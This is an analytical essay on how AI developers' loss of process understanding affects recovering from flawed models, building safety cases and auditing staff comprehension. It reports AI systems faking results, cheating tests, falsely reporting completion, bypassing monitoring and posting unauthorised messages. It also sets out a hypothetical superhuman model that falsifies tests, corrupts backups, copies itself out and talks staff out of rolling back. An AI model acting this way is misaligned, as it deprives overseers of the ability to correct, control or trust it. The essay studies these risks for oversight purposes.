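People remember Barings and the rating agencies because they failed, and failures alone can't show how dangerous a lack of understanding is. Suppose eight of ten failed banks had managers who didn't understand the business. If half of all banks have such managers, those banks are four times as likely to fail as the others, but if 80% of all banks have them, they are no more likely to fail. An inquiry into a collapse doesn't settle which is true, because it doesn't examine the banks that did well. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how a lack of understanding can cause harm than of how often it does.

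The everyday successes of delegation are also a biased sample. A patient who trusts a surgeon also relies on medical schools, licensing boards and the other people in the operating theatre, so a good result is evidence that the whole arrangement works. Trust in experts can also last a long time without being deserved. For centuries, doctors bled patients who trusted them, and neither the doctors nor the patients noticed that bleeding mostly did harm.

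Even so, delegation works often enough to show that directing work one can't assess isn't reckless in itself. This is reassuring about AI agents whose results people can check quickly and independently, as with much ordinary programming. It is much less reassuring about agents that do alignment research or design evaluations, where results are hard to measure, the agents have little to lose, and the only rival experts may be other models. People also improved these human arrangements by learning from disasters they survived. The Dutch bank ING took over Barings within days of its collapse, and banks everywhere could study what had gone wrong.

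## Whether people could still roll back, repair or rebuild AI systems

The collapse of Barings Bank didn't bring down the world's other banks, because plenty of them were still working and people knew how to run one. The danger of a flaw in an AI system also depends on what people can do once they find it. Even a serious accident may become a catastrophe only if people can't undo the flaw, because it then goes on doing harm after everyone knows about it.

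### Four kinds of recovery

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model fakes experimental results. It can stop the model by cutting off its access to computers. It can roll back by replacing the model with an earlier one. It can repair the model by fixing whatever caused the faking and retraining it. Or, if the company no longer trusts any of its models or the code they wrote, its staff can rebuild the system without AI help.

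| Kind of recovery | What the company needs | What its staff need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Control of the hardware, and some way to manage without the model | Where copies of the model are running |
| Rolling back | An earlier model's weights, and software and chips that can still run it | Which earlier version doesn't have the flaw |
| Repairing | The training code, suitable data and computing power | What caused the flaw, and how to tell whether it has gone |
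| Rebuilding without AI | Data, code and tools that nobody has reason to distrust, chips, and enough engineers | How to do nearly every step of development |

An AI model is easy to store. One with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The knowledge people need is harder to store. Somebody can switch off a model without knowing how it works, so losing process understanding does little damage to a company's ability to stop a model, but much more to its ability to repair one.

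People can repair an AI system successfully when they know what caused the problem. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during very long tasks. It trained a model specifically to remember them, and that model stayed aligned for longer.

Rebuilding without AI would be a huge job. If Anthropic's engineers merged code at their 2024 rate, they would need about eight years to rewrite the code they now merge in a year, although they could surely do without much of it.

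### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is the best real test so far of whether a leading company can stop. On July 20, it shut down the service that ran code for training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped running its leading models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume.

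Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks. On August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". The expanded monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

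On August 7, OpenAI restricted its upcoming model Astra further, after early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

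So a leading company can stop a large part of its most valuable work, at considerable cost, when it has a good enough reason. OpenAI also had other models, which its researchers switched to within days.

The pause was still a fairly mild test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes it as covering some aspects of training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping", and reported that Anthropic believes its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI's staff also didn't have to work without agents, and still relied on them heavily in mid-August.

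OpenAI also did not have to give up a model for good. It released Astra on September 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, about six weeks after the shutdown. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the pause mentions any attempt by agents to prevent it, so the episode provides no evidence about what would happen if a model resisted.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

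To roll back, repair or rebuild an AI system rather than just stop it, a company needs people who can work on the system themselves. There are small signs that people at OpenAI are getting less practice at this. Several teams held sessions where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. OpenAI says this is because agents are very good at this sort of troubleshooting, which is ordinarily a benefit. But researchers probably also learned how the infrastructure works in those sessions.

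*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. A designer automates most of a job because people are slow and make mistakes, then leaves a person to take over when the automation fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the machine may become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

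Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching couldn't replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The early automated plants worked partly because the people watching them had once run them by hand. These operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations wouldn't have. AI companies are in a similar position, since many of their senior researchers learned the work before agents could do it. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely get to intervene.

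Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored about 50% on the 27-point quiz, compared with 65% for the group without it, a difference of 4.15 points. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, though all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the others ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, the skill people would need most to repair a system. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran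 into more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

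The experiment measured less than an hour of learning, with an assistant much weaker than today's agents. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people don't have to think about how to phrase each question. The experiment did not test whether experts forget what they already know. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from never-skilling, in which beginners never become good. Bainbridge worried about both, but Shen and Tamkin's evidence is about never-skilling, even though more than half of their participants had at least seven years' coding experience.

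A company can't tell from its staff's ordinary output who could manage without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and points out that two people can produce the same work with AI while one is learning from it and the other isn't. Results from contests that ban AI seem to show who is learning. An AI company could run a similar test by having some engineers diagnose a broken training run without agents a few times a year.

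### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

In 2000, the US government began a programme to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. The warhead contains a secret material code-named Fogbank, which workers had last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how to make Fogbank. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

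The agency knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and look for a substitute, but it fell short on all three. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, staff found problems with the finished material, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The overrun was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

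Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. But the records didn't mention, and the original workers hadn't known, that a later step depended on an impurity left by their purification process. The new plant purified the material more thoroughly, which made the final product worse. Once staff understood this, they added the impurity back.

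Fogbank is a fairly hopeful example because people recovered the lost process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that NNSA had been making the material successfully since spring 2008. Forgetting was only one cause of the delay, and GAO blames much of it on poor management. The government also had time to wait, because the Navy kept its old warheads in service by replacing ageing parts. A company that distrusted its models while its competitors kept going would be under much more pressure to take a shortcut.

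AI developers can copy files exactly, an advantage the people who made Fogbank lacked. A company that has kept its old code, data and settings can run them again, including any accidental feature that turns out to matter. It loses this advantage when someone cleans up or rewrites the pipeline, as AI agents now constantly do, because the changes might remove something that nobody knew was important. In its list of lessons from an earlier warhead, NNSA warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

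### When the backup has the same flaw

An exact backup also preserves any flaws that entered the pipeline before the company saved it, so rolling back would restore an earlier version of the problem. For example, going from GPT-5.5 back to GPT-5.4 would not get rid of OpenAI's goblins, because they started with GPT-5.1.

People often find out late how old a problem is. In August 2026, the technology executive Dan Shipper told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was "apparently more long-term and widespread than they initially thought" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). His account is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's later finding that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages from agents in May.

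If staff have a reliable test for the flaw, they can find a clean version quickly. They can test the version halfway through the series, work out which half the flaw first appeared in, and repeat the process on that half. With 64 stored versions, this takes about six tests, provided the flaw persists once it appears. But if the flaw shows up only after a particular cue, every version could pass the test. The company might then restore a flawed model and trust it more than the one it replaced.

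Returning to old weights also doesn't fix any flaws in the shared training code, and it loses later improvements. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Going back to GPT-5.6 Sol would give up those changes, although a less capable model can also do less damage.

### When going back costs too much

A company may have a clean backup and still not use it. Suppose rolling back would cost $1 billion in lost work, and a suspected flaw would cost the company $10 billion if it turned out to be real. Rolling back is worth it if the flaw is at least 10% likely to be real. If the company comes to depend on the newer model so much that rolling back would cost $5 billion, that threshold rises to 50%, so the company needs much stronger evidence before it will use the same backup. The calculation leaves out harm to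 people outside the company, unless the law makes the company pay for it.

Some systems also become dangerous to switch off. Bainbridge noted that automatic shutdown is the obvious choice where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air must stay under control until it lands. OpenAI expects its models to soon drive most of its security work, including defence against other models. If it then had to shut those models down because they might be misaligned, it would lose its main defence when it was most worried about an attack.

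Companies could keep the cost of rollbacks down by practising them. Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations for teams, and a team that repeatedly failed would have to roll back the affected releases. This penalty would also give companies a good reason to keep their older versions usable.

### Older models and open weights as a fallback

The best reason for optimism is that the world doesn't have to recover the newest AI to avoid a catastrophe. The world managed without any of these systems a few years ago. Companies keep older models, and anyone can download the weights of many others, so no single developer controls all the copies. Researchers have also published many of the methods for training such models. If a company lost the ability to build its latest model without AI, it could use an older model that it trusts more to help rebuild it, which is much easier than doing without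 AI.

This seems right about a flaw in one company's models, as long as people can still stop them. It is less convincing if most companies' models share the flaw, for example because companies trained them on each other's output. Published methods also leave out many practical details that people learn by doing the work, so the fallback gets weaker as the people who trained models by hand retire or lose practice, even if every file survives. Open weights help people roll back, but they also make a flawed model harder to stop, because nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

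### A system that prevents its own replacement

Lermen expects that people can still carry out these kinds of recovery with today's systems, but not necessarily with a strongly superhuman misaligned one. Such a system might damage the stored weights, falsify the tests that staff use to pick a clean version, or copy itself to computers outside the company. It might also persuade people that they didn't need to roll back.

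No experiment can show what a strongly superhuman system would do, so this remains an argument about what such a system could achieve. The events of July 2026 make parts of it easier to believe. Agents well short of that level got into OpenAI's research infrastructure and set up a new message board within days of losing the old one. However, OpenAI managed to shut the service down.

Some of these dangers have simple countermeasures. An agent can't alter a hard drive in a locked room, and a company can keep the power supply to its chips under controls that no agent can reach. These measures are cheap, and a company can put them in place without understanding its models. But it has to do so before a model is capable enough to interfere, and the measures don't help if the model has convinced the people who control them that nothing is wrong.

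## Making a safety case for a model whose development nobody fully understands

A company has to decide how far to trust a model before giving it access to anything important, because the company may not be able to revoke that access. A safety case sets out the reasons for such a decision so that other people can check them. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

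For example, a company might claim that its new model won't sabotage the training code it is about to work on. It could cite 10,000 test runs without a sabotage attempt, and argue that a model inclined to sabotage would have tried at least once. The argument assumes that the model didn't recognise the tests, and that the program checking the runs could spot sabotage. When a company lays out its case like this, a critic can challenge each part separately. To defend the assumptions, staff often need to know how the company made the model and the tests.

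### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A company can argue that a model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that people can trust it.

| Argument | Typical evidence | What someone must know about the development process |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the harm | It fails tests of the abilities it would need | Whether training could have taught it to hide those abilities |
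| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Monitors catch planted attacks | What the safeguards cover, and whether training has distorted the reasoning that monitors read |
| People can trust the model | It behaves well in tests and shows no sign of hidden aims | What training rewarded, what was in the data, and which models produced or scored it |

The first argument depends least on understanding how the model was developed. If a model can't write working attack code even when people try hard to get it to, it hardly matters how the company trained it. But there are fewer and fewer things that companies' models can't do. According to a blog commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low in August 2026, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

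The second argument works even for a model that nobody trusts, but someone has to understand the safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Better tests of the classifiers wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the classifiers could work perfectly wherever they ran, and someone had to know which traffic they didn't cover.

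A safety case that relies on trusting the model requires the most knowledge of how it was developed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is a worked example. It considers eight pathways to harm, including sabotage of decisions inside major governments, all listed in METR's review (2026). Anthropic's first general claim is about what to expect of such a model before testing, given the model's training incentives and experience with earlier models. The second is that the alignment tests found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that there was little risk of contamination having spoiled the results. The third is that Opus 4.6 couldn't have undermined those tests, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks.

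To support the first two claims, someone has to know what the incentives were and what was in the data. The third depends less on that knowledge, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

### How the evidence adds up

Safety cases usually combine several pieces of evidence, and the total depends heavily on how the pieces are related. Say a company thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 1. It then makes three findings, each ten times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the findings are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 10:

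1 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 and the chance that the model is safe is 99.9%

If the second and third findings merely repeat the first, perhaps because three agents ran the same test with the same scoring code, they add nothing. The odds that the model is safe are then 10 to 1, so the chance that it is unsafe is about 9% instead of 0.1%. Someone who read only the three write-ups might not be able to tell whether the findings were independent. They would have to know how the agents produced them, so even adding up the evidence takes some process understanding.

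The arithmetic is different when a case needs several claims to be true at once. If five claims are each 95% certain and all of them are necessary, the case as a whole is guaranteed only:

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%

If a safety case depends on five claims and a company is 95% certain of each, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. That is the worst case, where no two claims ever fail together. The chance is 77% (0.95⁵) if the claims are independent, and 95% if they always fail together. To guarantee 99% overall, the company would need to be 99.8% certain of each claim.

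When a safety case needs several claims to all be true, it is less likely to fail if those claims share causes of failure than if they fail independently. But when several findings support the same claim, shared causes of failure weaken their combined support. Most real cases contain both necessary claims and supporting findings, so a company can't be cautious simply by assuming that everything is correlated or that nothing is.

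### When each model helps to assess the next

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over this work. People first build an agent that can do alignment research, then confirm that it isn't scheming. Copies of this agent help people to align its successor and to estimate the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the successor, which helps to assess the model after that. Supporters hope that if each step in capability is small, each agent will be able to assess the next.

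Bowkis and colleagues worry about a case where no agent is scheming and the assessment looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next model.

They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success that a fuzzy task lacks. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

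Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so alignment researchers often test something else, such as honesty in artificial scenarios or the behaviour of a smaller model. They then have to judge how much the results show about what the powerful model would do in that position.

People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be harder to find. The first is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. If 80 of an agent's 100 errors are noticeable and training removes nine tenths of those, the total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 71%.

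Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Because agents share weights and training, their errors are more correlated than those of different people. Agents also produce far more research, so there are more pairs of papers that could share a hidden flaw. Ten papers contain 45 pairs, and a thousand contain 499,500. Finally, aligning a superhuman system may involve arguments that people can't follow at all.

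Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper triples the odds that the model isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would raise even odds to about 59,000 to 1 (3¹⁰). But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then produce the same ten results, those results are at most ten times as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is. The odds can't rise above 10 to 1, which leaves at least a 9% chance of scheming, however many papers rely on the same theory.

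In most sciences, later experiments or failures in use expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't rely on this in alignment, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. The agents would therefore have to get these judgements right the first time.

### How well the argument holds up

The argument is mostly conceptual, and its examples from current models are less worrying than they first appear. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents still produce a lot of bad work, but they count only failures that people caught. Undetectable errors leave no such evidence, so the claim that they will become common is hard to test.

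The risk also depends on what the agents' work replaces. In the example of the 100 errors, training left the 20 hidden errors unchanged. The danger grew only in that reviewers who had caught few mistakes might trust the work more. But if agents then do ten times as much research at the same error rate, there are 200 hidden errors, and the volume of work causes more of the harm than optimisation does. A company could avoid much of this by asking its agents for fewer and better experiments.

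Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap if agents make fewer errors than people, or if researchers who no longer write code spend the time they save on checking. They compare this with high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. But a compiler translates instructions much more predictably than an agent does. Researchers could also use the saved time to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

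The claim about learning from experience seems too strong for today's models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, and Anthropic revised its tests and its risk estimate after the incidents of 2026. But people would have to judge when a misaligned model could do too much damage for them to keep learning this way, and they can't check that judgement by trial and error.

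A company that doesn't know how its ten papers are related could also distrust the total, assume the worst, and report a 9% chance of scheming. That would protect it from false confidence, but the plan would stall because few people would accept such a risk from a very powerful system. Competition would then give the company a strong reason to find a more convenient assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents to make these judgements better. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can mark, and hope that the skill carries over. People could check whether it had only if they could also mark the harder task. The other is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate. Existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Having an agent choose the few papers that matter most would make the answers easier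 to combine, but the result would then depend on the agent's choice.

A more promising idea is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments designed to capture its findings. People could check those experiments properly, and fewer pieces of evidence would have fewer hidden connections between them, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

### What the companies' own reports say

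Companies already use AI to help prepare the evidence for their risk assessments. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" and may rely on models for tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations. Anthropic presents these as risks and doesn't say how often they happen. But they cast doubt on both the system and the evidence that it is safe.

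OpenAI has warned that recursive self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Its published figures imply that only one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went to a person for review. OpenAI monitors its models in most, but not all, deployment settings, and its agents have sometimes launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A safety case based on safeguards would have to account for these gaps.

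Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in detail. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Because models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

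METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available in the survey of 16 employees was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether they had all put the chance at 40% or at zero. Five employees didn't choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR's original review (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

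METR also objected to the structure of the argument. Anthropic treated a model's inability to fully automate AI research as enough to make the risk low. METR argued that progress could still accelerate dramatically if agents did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but evidence from public use isn't available when a company first decides whether to release a model, and it never becomes available for a model the company uses only internally.

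Something similar happened with Anthropic's pilot report in 2025. Anthropic says that METR and an internal team both endorsed the report's assessment of the risk but doubted some of its argument and evidence. Reviewers can worry less about a weak argument when they have other reasons to think a model can't do much harm. As those reasons disappear, they will have to rely more on the argument.

The reviewers' independence was also limited. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report, though METR published it without redactions. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on the computing power devoted to safety was dropped partway through METR's later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

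### Making understanding a condition of going ahead

Some researchers want companies to show that people understand the development process before continuing it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop with 20 participants, recommends that developers fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train their models, test them and establish that they are safe. It also recommends that developers not use AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI.

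This standard was meant to be in place by the time a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have probably passed that point, and both use AI to assess safety evidence. But Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools rather than "triggers for action", and they don't specify a test of full understanding.

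Chan and colleagues propose ways for a company to measure its oversight of AI work. It could instruct an agent to sabotage research in a controlled setting and count how often its oversight catches the attempt. It could record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI work and which actions agents may take without approval. It could also take a random sample of past AI-written code and analyses, and compare how closely people reviewed each one with how many defects were found later.

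The retrospectives are the most informative of these because they measure the errors themselves, but they are also among the hardest to carry out. The company would have to track which work AI had produced and decide what counts as a defect in a research paper, which experts may disagree about. It would also have little desire to publish the results. Bodkin and colleagues object that such measurements come too late and that nobody has set a threshold at which a company must stop.

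Their oral examinations, which they call comprehension audits, do have a stopping rule. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The staff have to answer without AI help, but they need only a reasonable familiarity with the results. The audit tests whether they understood the work when they approved it, so cramming beforehand shouldn't help. If they fail, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem.

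Auditors can examine only a sample of all contributions. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance takes 90 audits if 5% would fail, and 459 if 1% would. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a company-wide loss of understanding, but poor at finding a single reward signal that nobody understands. A company would do better to audit every important change to rewards, evaluations and monitors.

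With five people in each, the meetings for 17 audits would take about 130 hours of staff time, less than one employee works in a month. The greater burden is that people would have to slow the agents down to a speed at which they could follow the work, or fail the audit. Companies would also need auditors with the skills of their own researchers, and few such people work for independent organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, though neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company.

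A deeper objection is that an audit can confirm that staff can explain their decisions without showing that the model is safe. A team can explain exactly why it chose a reward and still be wrong about what a model will learn from it. The audits also don't cover the root causes of a model's behaviour, which may be the source of the danger. Staff might also be repeating a fluent but mistaken explanation they learned from the agent that did the work.

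Safety cases can fail when the people preparing them assume the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

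Bodkin and colleagues call audits "an early warning and a safety brake" and don't present them as proof that a model is safe. An audit can at least establish that someone understands the assumptions behind a safety case, such as what data went into training or whether two tests shared their scoring code. Some indirect evidence also suggests that this would reduce errors. The studies they cite found that software had fewer defects after release when more people took part in reviewing it, and that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision.

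Chan and colleagues' retrospectives could test the objection. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot whose results wouldn't restrict development. A company could then follow the audited work for a year and count the serious defects found in it. If teams that failed the audit had three times as many defects in their work as teams that passed, the audits would be measuring something that matters for safety. If the rates were the same, staff would probably just be learning to pass examinations. The comparison would reveal little about sabotage or very rare faults, because few of those would turn up in a year.
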